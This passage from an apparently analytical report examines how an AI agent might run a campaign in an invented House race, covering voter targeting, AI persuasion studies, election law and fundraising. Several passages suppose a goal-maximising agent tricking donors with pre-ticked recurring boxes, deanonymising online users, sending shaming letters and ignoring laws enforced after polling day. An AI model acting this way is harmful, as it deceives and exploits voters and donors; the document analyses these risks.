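Campaigns can't observe how the same person would respond both with and without a call, so they estimate the difference by experiment. They call a random selection of voters, leave similar voters alone, and survey both groups afterwards. If renters who got the call support the candidate more than renters who didn't, and homeowners show no such gap, the campaign calls renters. Analysts call this uplift modelling. When the aim is to mobilise voters, campaigns can skip the survey because the voter file eventually shows who voted.

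Obama's 2012 campaign did this on a large scale. According to the journalist Sasha Issenberg, volunteers attempted 500,000 persuasive phone conversations with randomly chosen voters, and analysts used follow-up polling to score how easily each voter could be persuaded, from 0 to 10. Campaigns also test advertisements this way. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. In *Does Microtargeting Work?* (2021), Jacobs-Harukawa combined voter scoring with advertisement testing. During the 2020 election, he showed people one of five anti-Biden advertisements at random and trained a model to predict each viewer's opinion of Biden afterwards from the advertisement and the viewer's traits.

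In the invented race, the agent has a message about rents and can deliver it in conversations that cost $20 each. The effects below are invented and generous.

| Group | Voters | Support without a conversation | Support with one | Conversions if the agent contacts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm supporters | 120,000 | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Undecided renters | 30,000 | 42% | 46% | 1,200 |
| Undecided homeowners | 30,000 | 50% | 49% | −300 |
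| Firm opponents | 120,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |

An agent with only support scores would target voters with mid-range scores and contact all 60,000 undecided voters. That costs $1.2 million and yields 900 conversions, or $1,333 each. Contacting the homeowners loses votes, even though their scores of 50 make them look like the most promising targets.

Suppose the agent has run an experiment and learned to contact only renters. Its housing data is out of date, so a fifth of the 30,000 people on its list are homeowners. Contacting the 24,000 renters gains 960 conversions and contacting the 6,000 homeowners loses 60, for a net gain of 900, the same as before. The agent has spent $600,000, or $667 per conversion. Better prediction has saved it $600,000, and perfect housing data would lower the cost to $500 per conversion.

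The experiment costs money too. If the agent surveys 10,000 undecided voters at $20 each and calls half of them beforehand, it spends $300,000, half of what it saves. That sample is just large enough to detect the true gap of 5 percentage points between renters and homeowners, since the estimate would have a standard error of about 2 points. But an analyst who didn't suspect that housing mattered might check 50 traits, and two or three useless ones would look important by chance. Uplift models therefore need far more data than support scores do, and small campaigns have rarely been able to afford them.

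An AI agent could make it cheaper to collect and use data on voters. It could choose at random whom to call first, read every canvasser's notes, and revise its estimates each night without a team of analysts. It would still need enough voters to answer its surveys.

### Cambridge Analytica

Many people's idea of voter data comes from Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's in 2016. The psychologist Aleksandr Kogan built a personality quiz on Facebook that about 300,000 people took. At the time, Facebook let such apps also collect data on users' friends, and it later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica against Facebook's rules.

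Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted of having four or five thousand data points on every American adult and a model that predicted each one's personality. But Britain's Information Commissioner, who seized the company's servers, reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly well known and used common software. Its models had some success on the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate on anyone else. Some of its staff doubted that the models worked as advertised. The Commissioner didn't estimate how many voters the company had swayed, and no investigation has shown that it changed the result of an election.

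### What tailoring a message is worth

Researchers have since tested the kind of targeted messaging Nix was selling. In most of their experiments, some people see a message chosen or written for them, and others see the best single message for everyone.

MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the best-known of these, which Ben Tappin and colleagues ran in 2022. They showed over 23,000 people video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and trained a model on the responses. They then showed over 5,000 more people either the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, or one the model had picked for them. Targeting by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than using the best single advertisement. Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further gain. The benefit varied considerably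 between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment in which the model chose which policy to raise with each person.

A campaign can therefore get most of this benefit from the party registration it already holds. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that targeting was often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

People made the advertisements in that study in advance, but a language model can write a new message for each reader. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether this makes messages more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote messages using up to nine facts about each reader, such as age, education and party. Other participants received a message tailored to the wrong traits, or the model's best untailored message. The table shows how many percentage points each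 kind of message moved opinion.

| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored wrongly | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The untailored messages did better on average, though their lead over the correctly tailored ones could have been due to chance. Using nine facts worked no better than using one.

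This result is now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is far behind current models. Hackenburg and Margetts offer explanations with different implications for newer models. Perhaps the best arguments on these issues appeal to nearly everybody, in which case a better writer would gain little from knowing the reader. Or perhaps GPT-4 misjudged what different groups believe and wrote to stereotypes, in which case a model that understands people better would do better. They didn't rule out the second explanation, and *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) repeats that their result might be a lower bound.

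Newer evidence fits the first explanation better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. They gave some models the person's opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on personal data. Personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also from 2025, found no clear advantage for customised messages over a single generic one.

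A gain of 0.43 points is small but real. If each point of opinion became a percentage point of conversions, which is optimistic, personalising 100,000 conversations in the invented race would add 430 conversions and cut the 6,000-vote deficit by 860. An agent that already holds the data and can write the messages at almost no cost would personalise them, but the gain would not justify spending much to acquire the data.

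Matching messages to personality has better reported results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports small, consistent gains in four studies and calculates that tailoring would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. However, that calculation counts people as persuaded if they rated an advertisement's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale. People may admire an advertisement without changing their minds, which is largely why *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. Warnings don't seem to help much. In three studies with pop-up warnings, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), the personality-matched advertisements were still more persuasive.

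None of these experiments measured how much a campaign saves by contacting the right people, because the researchers had already chosen the participants. Data that identifies the undecided renters could therefore still be very valuable, even if the estimated effects of tailoring are low.

### Simulated voters

Surveying 10,000 people is slow and expensive, so campaigns have begun to poll simulated people instead. Aaru, a company founded in 2024, gives each of thousands of AI agents an age, an income, a postcode and other traits so that together they resemble a real population, and then polls them. Republican campaigns have used it to test advertisements before paying to run them, according to Axios. They have also used MiroFish, which uses polls and news stories to forecast how opinion will react to an event. According to WPP's *MiroFish*, the program has a language model list the people,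 organisations and relationships in the user's documents, creates simulated characters to match, lets them debate for a set number of rounds and then produces a single answer. WPP, an advertising group, tested it on daily stock market movements, which is a quite different task from predicting voters.

Aaru's public record of predicting elections is mixed. It predicted that Kamala Harris would win in 2024, and its co-founder Cameron Fink said afterwards that the forecast had been within the margin of error (Mendoza, 2024, *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*). *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a later success, a simulation of New York's mayoral primary that came within 2,000 votes of the count. Aaru had built its simulated voters from data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders. But the article gives turnout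 as nearly 2 million, which is far more than voted in the primary and close to the general election figure, so it isn't clear which contest Aaru predicted. The company hasn't disclosed how its model works.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test on 14 races in November 2026. Five weeks before the vote, Verasight created 1,000 simulated voters per state and used a version of GPT-6 to estimate how each would vote. The model could not have been trained on the results, because the elections hadn't happened yet.

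| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people and would lose business if simulation worked, but it published its method in advance, and the polls also did badly. The comparison covers only Verasight's own simulation, and Aaru's might be better. Neither the polls nor the simulation would help much in the invented race, where the candidates are 2 points apart.

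Differences between groups of simulated voters usually ran in the right direction but were too small. The simulations were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. This is more troubling for the agent, because these groups include many of the voters a campaign most wants to persuade or mobilise.

Predicting a change in opinion is harder still. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulation of a 2010 Facebook experiment that sent voting reminders to 61 million people. The simulation tended to exaggerate the effects, partly because its voters saw messages for 30 days while Facebook's users saw them only on election day. If a simulator exaggerates every effect equally, the agent will still pick the right message but spend too much on it. The agent may pick the wrong message if the simulator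 exaggerates some effects more than others. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that researchers often check only whether such simulations produce plausible text, while readers take them as models of cause and effect.

A sensible agent would use simulated voters to narrow down its drafts, perhaps from 1,000 to ten, and then test those ten on people. Some of the ten would still have been selected because of a quirk of the simulator, and this will happen more often the more drafts the agent tries.

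### Learning about people from what they write

AI can also infer people's political leanings from what they write about other subjects. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o posts by 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party, and by about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in a Republican or a Democratic forum. They scored its guesses about the writers' leanings by F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would get about 0.5 here and a perfect record 1. From non-political posts alone, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit. It did best when it relied on the posts it was most confident about. Posts about religion were more informative than posts about sport or music, and mentions of Taylor Swift or Tesla were useful clues.

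These users were more partisan than most people, so an ordinary voter's party would be harder to infer. In states where voters register by party, the agent can look it up. Inference would add more in other states, or for things that no voter file records, such as whether someone worries about rent.

To use any of this, the agent must connect an online account to a name on the file. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) cites *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) as evidence that AI agents can identify the people behind pseudonyms at scale from their writing. An agent could identify thousands of local Reddit users for little more than the cost of computing, whereas a human campaign would probably not have paid researchers to do it.

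Campaigns now have chatbots that ask voters by text message what they care about. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that a person usually sends the first text and the AI takes over when somebody replies. The bots record what each voter wants, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. Vector Political, one of the companies selling these chatbots, had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It told NPR that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those continue for ten or more texts.

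At those rates, texting all 300,000 expected voters in the invented race would bring 15,000 to 30,000 replies and between 1,500 and 6,000 long conversations. However much they change minds, these conversations would be very useful to the agent as data, because they record voters' concerns in their own words, already attached to a name and phone number. The main weakness is that people who chat with a campaign by text aren't typical, and the agent would learn least about those who ignore its messages.

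An agent that talks to the same voters every month can also ask whether they have changed their minds, which partly makes up for the secrecy of the ballot. Companies expect the data to remain useful after the election. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that what they gathered in 2026 will help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences.

### Legal limits

US law leaves the agent much freedom. Each state decides who may obtain its voter file, what the file contains and what people may do with it. Most states let candidates and parties obtain the file for campaigning, and many forbid commercial use. California, for example, allows use of its file for election, political, scholarly, journalistic and governmental purposes. Many states also withhold the addresses of some people at risk, such as victims of domestic violence.

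Commercial data is subject to looser rules. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws such as California's mostly apply to businesses above a certain size, so they seldom apply to campaigns directly, though they can apply to a campaign's suppliers. Since August 2026, California has required data brokers to act on deletion requests that residents file through a single state website. Campaigns that use chatbots in North Dakota and California must, according to NPR, tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, but this doesn't stop the assistant from recording their answers.

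In the European Union, much of what this section describes would be illegal without the voter's consent. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, treats political opinions as sensitive data. Organisations may process them only under specific exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented or when a party is handling data on its own members and regular contacts. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait is also sensitive data. By that reasoning, a guess about which party someone supports, based on their posts about Tesla, has the same protection as a record of their party membership.

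A second law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online must have collected it from the person concerned, with explicit consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data for this purpose, even with consent, and bans targeting people more than a year below voting age. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply.

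Both European laws rely heavily on fines, which regulators usually impose long after polling day, so the laws would deter a goal-maximising agent only if an investigation might become public before the vote.

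## Raising money and building donor networks

The campaign in the invented race starts with $4 million, and the agent can try to raise more. American law limits what each donor may give a candidate but not what the candidate may spend, so another donor is always useful. Fundraising can also pay for itself, because a campaign can spend what it raises on finding more donors. But campaign spending wins fewer votes than most people would expect from the amounts spent.

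### Where the money comes from

The FEC, the Federal Election Commission, publishes the limits on gifts from individuals. For 2025 and 2026 they are:

| Recipient | Most that one person may give |
|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election |
| Ordinary political action committee | $5,000 a year |
| State and local party | $10,000 a year |
| National party committee, main account | $44,300 a year |
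| Super PAC | No limit |

The contribution limit applies separately to the primary and the general election, so one person can give a House candidate $7,000 in total. Raising $1 million takes 143 people who give that much, or 25,000 who give $40. Candidates can give their own campaigns as much as they like.

Most small donors give online, to Democrats through ActBlue and to Republicans through WinRed. Both platforms keep about 4% of each gift. They store card details so that a returning donor can give again with one tap. Campaigns reach donors by email and text, using lists they have built, rented or swapped with other campaigns. A rental or swap doesn't count as a political gift if the renter pays the market price or the swapped lists are equal in value.

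An agent might look for donors in the FEC's public records, which name everyone who has given a campaign more than $200. It could copy the records in minutes, but using the names to ask for money is illegal. Committees may put a few invented names in their reports to catch anyone who does.

Large donors often matter more for the people they know than for the $7,000 they can give themselves. A "bundler" persuades friends and colleagues to give and gets credit for the total. George W. Bush's 2000 campaign gave the title "Pioneer" to those who raised $100,000. Campaigns must disclose lobbyists who bundle more than $23,300, according to Mondaq, but they needn't name other bundlers. The agent could work out whom to phone, but wealthy donors will probably expect the call to come from the candidate.

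Super PACs don't need many donors. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk was the biggest donor of the 2026 midterms, giving more than $400 million. That is a hundred times the invented campaign's budget.

Britain, by contrast, caps spending. In the last weeks before the 2024 general election, a candidate for Parliament could spend £11,390 plus 8p or 12p per registered voter, usually less than £21,000 in all. An outside group could spend up to £700 for or against a candidate, and parties had a separate, much larger national limit. At the higher rate, a candidate in an American district with 500,000 registered voters could spend £71,390, or roughly $95,000. An agent working under such a cap would reach it early and have no use for more donors. It would then rely on the cheapest methods, so cheap AI labour might matter more in Britain than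 in the United States.

### Who may plan with whom

A super PAC is exempt from the limits only while it acts independently of the candidate. If the two plan an advertisement together, it counts as a gift to the candidate, which super PACs can't make, according to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*. To decide whether an advertisement is coordinated, the FEC considers who paid for it, what it contains and how the two sides dealt with each other. A request from the candidate can be enough, as can a shared contractor who passes on the campaign's private plans. One AI agent therefore couldn't lawfully run the campaign and also use the campaign's private plans to direct a super PAC's advertisements. Canvassing is an exception, since the FEC advised in 2024 that a super PAC could plan door-knocking with a campaign.

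The Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates on 30 June 2026, in NRSC v. FEC. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, had challenged the limits. For most House nominees the limit was $65,300, according to Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*. National parties and the federal accounts of state parties can now spend unlimited sums in coordination with a candidate (Covington, 2026).

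In 2001 the Court upheld limits on coordinated party spending, partly because large donors might gain undue influence over officeholders. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court now accepts only one reason for restricting campaign money: preventing the exchange of gifts for official acts, or the appearance of it. A donor seeking a favour could still give a large sum to the party, which could spend it as the candidate wished. The Court thought other rules dealt with this risk well enough, because gifts to candidates remain limited, parties must disclose their donors, and a gift earmarked for one candidate counts towards that candidate's limit. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) reports that lawyers for the Democratic Party had argued that "the potential for actual or apparent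 corruption is obvious".

Akin's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties* points out that the ruling doesn't change how much people may give to parties, and super PACs still can't coordinate their advertisements with candidates. Hong and colleagues expect candidates and parties to use joint fundraising committees more, which raise money for both. In the invented race, a single donor could give such a committee $61,300 in a year: $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for a national party committee and $10,000 for the state party. Before the ruling, two such donors would have given the national committee more than it could spend in coordination with the candidate. Now it can spend as much as it wants on the race. The agent's best fundraising pitch might therefore be to the party itself, since a candidate at 49% has a good case for party funding.

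### Reinvesting in fundraising

Suppose the agent sets aside $200,000 of its $4 million in the first month to find donors through advertisements, rented lists and text messages. Assume that the gifts arrive within two months, and that the first dollar spent brings in $2. The return then falls by 10 cents with every $100,000 spent, because the keenest donors give first. If *S* is the total spent so far, in millions of dollars, then

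return on the next dollar = 2 − *S*.

The total raised, also in millions, is 2*S* − *S*²/2. The agent puts everything it raises back into finding donors until spending another dollar would raise a dollar or less.

| Months | Spent on finding donors | Raised | In the fund afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | $200,000 | $380,000 | $380,000 |
| 3–4 | $380,000 | $612,000 | $612,000 |
| 5–6 | $420,000 | $508,000 | $700,000 |

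In the fifth month the agent has $612,000 but spends only $420,000. That brings its total spending to $1 million, at which point the next dollar would bring in only $1. The original $200,000 has become $700,000. In the earlier budget example, $4 million left the race tied and a fifth million would have shifted the margin by 900 votes. At that rate the extra $500,000 would shift it by about 450 votes, enough to win the seat.

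The agent could easily keep fundraising for too long. When it has spent $1 million, it has raised an average of $1.50 for each dollar, so fundraising still looks very profitable. But if it continued until the average fell to a dollar, it would spend $2 million to raise $2 million and gain nothing. A consultant who earns a percentage of the money raised might want to continue that long. An agent that cares only about votes would stop at $1 million, provided it measured its returns correctly. Some people who give after seeing an advertisement would have given anyway, so the agent would need to leave some likely donors alone for comparison, as it does when it tests persuasion.

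The reinvestment takes little away from persuasion in the meantime, because the agent was going to save most of its persuasion money for the last weeks. A scheme that began in September would have time for only one round. Early money also attracts more money, because large donors and party committees see a full account as a sign that the candidate can win. The Democratic fundraising group EMILY's List is named after this idea, with EMILY standing for "Early Money Is Like Yeast".

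### Alarmist emails and pre-ticked boxes

Campaigns were optimising their fundraising appeals long before they had AI agents. Obama's 2012 campaign tested many versions of its fundraising emails on small groups of supporters, then sent the winner to everyone else. One email with the subject line "I will be outspent" raised more than $2.6 million. The tests suggested that the weakest alternative would have raised about $400,000, a difference large enough that a campaign soon learns to write worried appeals.

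Arunesh Mathur and colleagues studied more than 300,000 political emails from the 2020 election cycle and found that manipulative tactics were normal. The typical sender used sensational clickbait and similar pressure in 37% of emails and outright deception in 5%, such as making a first email look like part of an existing conversation.

Donald Trump's 2020 campaign put a pre-ticked box on its donation pages that made a single gift recurring. The campaign later changed the interval from monthly to weekly and surrounded the box with bold text and capitals, according to Refinery29 (2021). Victor Amelino, a 78-year-old Californian, gave $990 in September and was charged the same amount seven more times, for a total of almost $8,000.

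From mid-October 2020 to the end of the year, Trump's campaign, the Republican National Committee and their joint accounts sent online donors more than 530,000 refunds, worth $64.3 million. Joe Biden's campaign and the equivalent Democratic committees issued 37,000, worth $5.6 million. These figures come from a New York Times investigation quoted in Election Law Blog's *Must-read Shane Goldmacher NYT piece*. Trump's operation refunded 10.7% of what it raised through WinRed, while Biden's refunded 2.2% of what it raised through ActBlue. Campaigns also return gifts that exceed the legal limit, so not every refund involved a ticked box. In a Times article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a Trump spokesman said donors had formally disputed only 0.87% of the transactions, which is still about 200,000 disputes.

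Refunds do little to discourage an agent that cares only about the election, because many of them are paid after the vote. Suppose an unticked box brings in $40 per donor, while a ticked one brings in $60, of which $25 is refunded after polling day. Ticking the box would lose a business $5 per donor, but it gives the agent an extra $20 per donor to spend before the vote, in effect an interest-free loan from people who don't know they are lending. The Star Tribune's *Trump's repeating donation tactics led to millions in refunds into 2021* reports that WinRed's refunds continued well after the 2020 election, amounting to nearly 20% of what it raised in the first quarter of 2021. The agent may also lose few votes by angering donors, since many of those who give to a close House race live outside the district.

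The legal response was weak. In May 2021 the FEC asked Congress to ban pre-ticked boxes for recurring gifts, but Congress didn't. That August, *Trump's magic mark* (Salon, 2021) found dozens of other Republican candidates and committees using the boxes. State attorneys general used consumer protection law instead, and in 2023 a federal appeals court refused to stop Minnesota's investigation of WinRed.

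An agent could test thousands of appeals where a human team tests a few, and could vary them for each donor. If it measured only the money received before election day, it would probably find ways to frighten or trick people without being told to.

### What AI adds

Party committees already use AI for fundraising. A National Republican Senatorial Committee spokesperson told Axios that it was using AI to identify new small donors, but didn't give figures for the results. The best evidence on whether AI can talk people into giving comes from a charity experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026). The paper's other three experiments are about political opinions.

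The researchers recruited 18 professional fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their opponent, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a fundraiser, with Claude or, as a control, with an AI on an unrelated topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. Afterwards, each participant could donate any part of a £1 participation bonus to Save the Children.

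| | Extra donation per person, compared with the control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Professional fundraisers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| Claude | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |

Claude's effect was over three times as large as the fundraisers'. The ratio is uncertain because the estimate for the fundraisers is imprecise, but the 14.7p gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave to it gave more. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning participants another £1 to divide and could no longer detect either effect.

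This is good evidence that AI can ask for money well in writing, but it is not a reason to expect a campaign's income to triple. The participants were giving away a bonus they had just received rather than paying by bank card, and they were being paid to stay in the conversation. A campaign has to get people to reply first, and only 5–10% of the people Vector Political's chatbots texted did. Save the Children also appeals to people of any party, and its fundraisers can explain what a pound buys. It is much harder to say what $40 does for a candidate who is 6,000 votes behind. The professionals may also have been at a disadvantage in a text chat, where they couldn't paste in prepared answers.

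Cost probably matters more to a campaign than the ratio of 21 to 7. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a fundraiser's time costs about £23, which is far too much to spend on a small donor. An AI conversation costs very little, so a campaign could hold one with everybody on its list. In the invented race, if AI cut the cost of finding each donor by a fifth, the agent would spend $960,000 on fundraising instead of $1 million and make a profit of $720,000 instead of $500,000. The effect fades, but this matters less to the agent than it would to a charity, because the agent needs the money only until November and can ask again.

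### How many votes the money buys

Candidates who spend more usually win more votes, partly because donors prefer candidates who are likely to win. To isolate the effect of spending, the economist Steven Levitt studied House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, and compared changes in their spending with changes in the result. In a 1994 paper, he found that spending had an extremely small effect, regardless of which candidate spent the money. In *Freakonomics*, Levitt and Stephen Dubner later wrote that a losing candidate who doubled spending could expect to gain about one percentage point.

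By that rule, raising the invented campaign's budget from $4 million to $8 million would lift the candidate from 49% to a tie at 50%. The $500,000 profit from fundraising would add about a sixth of a point, or 500 conversions. Levitt's races took place before online advertising and modern voter data, so today's figure may differ. Still, a small effect is enough to matter in a close race, and most campaigns can't get a larger one by spending more.

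The 2026 elections showed that very large sums can achieve little. Super PACs linked to the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The other, Public First, is backed by Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. The table gives results from Sataua and, for the Texas primary, from Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

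| Race | AI-industry spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | About $15 million for Alex Bores, $8.1 million against | Bores lost |
| Texas 10th, Republican primary | $750,000 for Chris Gober | Gober won |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th, House | $857,000 for Scott Singer, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Singer lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
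| Montana 1st, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

In New York and Florida the two networks took opposite sides, and the side that spent more lost, though this doesn't show that the other side's money decided the races. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a commentator who noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat and thought the group knew it wasn't responsible.

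Super PACs can make their records look much better by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of roughly 92%. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) reported that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided in November. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, and most of that was crypto money. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that by late October the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

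Win rates are a poor measure of what money buys, even in close races. It was a bad year for Republicans, and Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million. A half-point gain would not have affected the win rate in a race lost by 4.4 points, though it would be worth 1,500 conversions in the invented race.

Money can also lose votes if people dislike where it comes from. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" on a night when voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate contest in June after attacking AI super PACs' money. At $1,333 per conversion, $500,000 of outside advertising would move 375 votes from the rival to the agent's candidate, and an effective attack on the donors could move as many back. The agent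 can turn down a gift to the campaign for that reason, but it can't stop a super PAC, which can keep advertising for the candidate even if the candidate publicly asks it to stop.

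## Talking to voters one at a time

The agent would spend part of its money talking to individual voters, as campaigns have long done at the door, by phone and by post. In experiments, a text conversation with an AI changes people's opinions more than one with a skilled human does. But the researchers pay people to take part, while a campaign has to get strangers to reply. In the best-documented case from 2026, about one in a hundred replied.

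### What human contact achieves

Research suggests that ordinary campaign contact persuades very few voters in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reviewed 40 earlier field experiments on real campaigns and added nine new ones. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election raised support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The nine new experiments tested door-to-door canvassing and also found an average effect of about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic figure they thought defensible was one in 175.

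If it converted one voter in 800, the agent in the invented race would have to contact 2.4 million voters to gain its 3,001 conversions. If it converted one in 175, it would have to contact 525,000, still far more than the 300,000 people expected to vote.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters can rely on the candidates' party labels and, by the last weeks of a campaign, have already heard most of what a canvasser could tell them. Results from other kinds of election fit this. Contact moved votes by about 3 points in ballot measures, which carry no party label. It also seemed to work in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, though the estimate was very imprecise. Contact more than two months before a general election had some effect when researchers measured it straight away, but the effect had gone in the studies that checked again later, so starting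 early may not win a campaign more votes than waiting.

Choosing which voters to talk to more carefully can help. Working America, whose canvassers took part in the nine new experiments, tested its conversations early in the election cycle to find out which voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition, according to a summary for campaigns by Kalla and Broockman. At that rate, about 54,000 conversations would win the invented race. However, Working America found such voters only in some elections, and few campaigns could afford the experiments.

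Getting supporters to vote is easier than converting opponents. In the best-known turnout experiment, *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer sent one of four letters to each of 80,003 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary. Turnout was 29.7% among voters in another 99,999 households that got no letter. A letter that appealed to civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, and one that also told people researchers were studying their voting raised it by 2.5. Listing the household's own voting record raised it by 4.9 points. Listing the neighbours' records as well, with a promise to tell everyone afterwards who had voted, raised it by 8.1. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* puts the cost of that last letter at $1.93 per extra vote, compared with about $20 for canvassing and over $35 for phone banks.

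The Michigan primary was a quiet election with few close contests. *Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017) tested similar letters in one of the most expensive and bitter elections in Wisconsin's history, the 2012 vote on whether to remove Governor Scott Walker. A progressive group sent the letters to over 600,000 likely opponents of Walker. Turnout rose by only 1.0 percentage point, at a cost of $52 per extra vote. Most recipients were going to vote anyway, and the letter had almost no effect on people with more than an 80% chance of voting. It raised turnout by 3.6 points among those with a 40% to 60% chance.

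Suppose the agent finds 40,000 supporters in that middle group. At the Wisconsin price of 55 cents a letter, it would spend $22,000 and gain 1,440 votes, almost a quarter of the 6,000-vote deficit. That is about $15 a vote, far below the $667 the campaign can afford. The agent would use letters to gain more votes if it could, but it would run out of supporters who might stay at home.

The letter also makes people angry. The Wisconsin group received 2,162 complaints, about one for every 300 households, which overwhelmed its staff and attracted critical press coverage. Green and Gerber had advised campaigns against using it. An AI agent could answer every complaint within seconds, which would remove one practical reason not to send the letter. An agent following the goal-maximising reading of its order would send the letter unless the backlash was likely to lose more than 1,440 votes.

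### What AI adds to a conversation

David Rand, who worked on two of the largest studies of AI persuasion, thinks their results are evidence against the common view that people's political views are very hard to change, according to Scientific American. The first study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), is the most relevant to a campaign because it concerns real candidates.

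More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the AI to be respectful, use facts and adapt its arguments to each person. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

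In the United States, a conversation moved people 2 to 3 points towards the AI's candidate on a 0 to 100 scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

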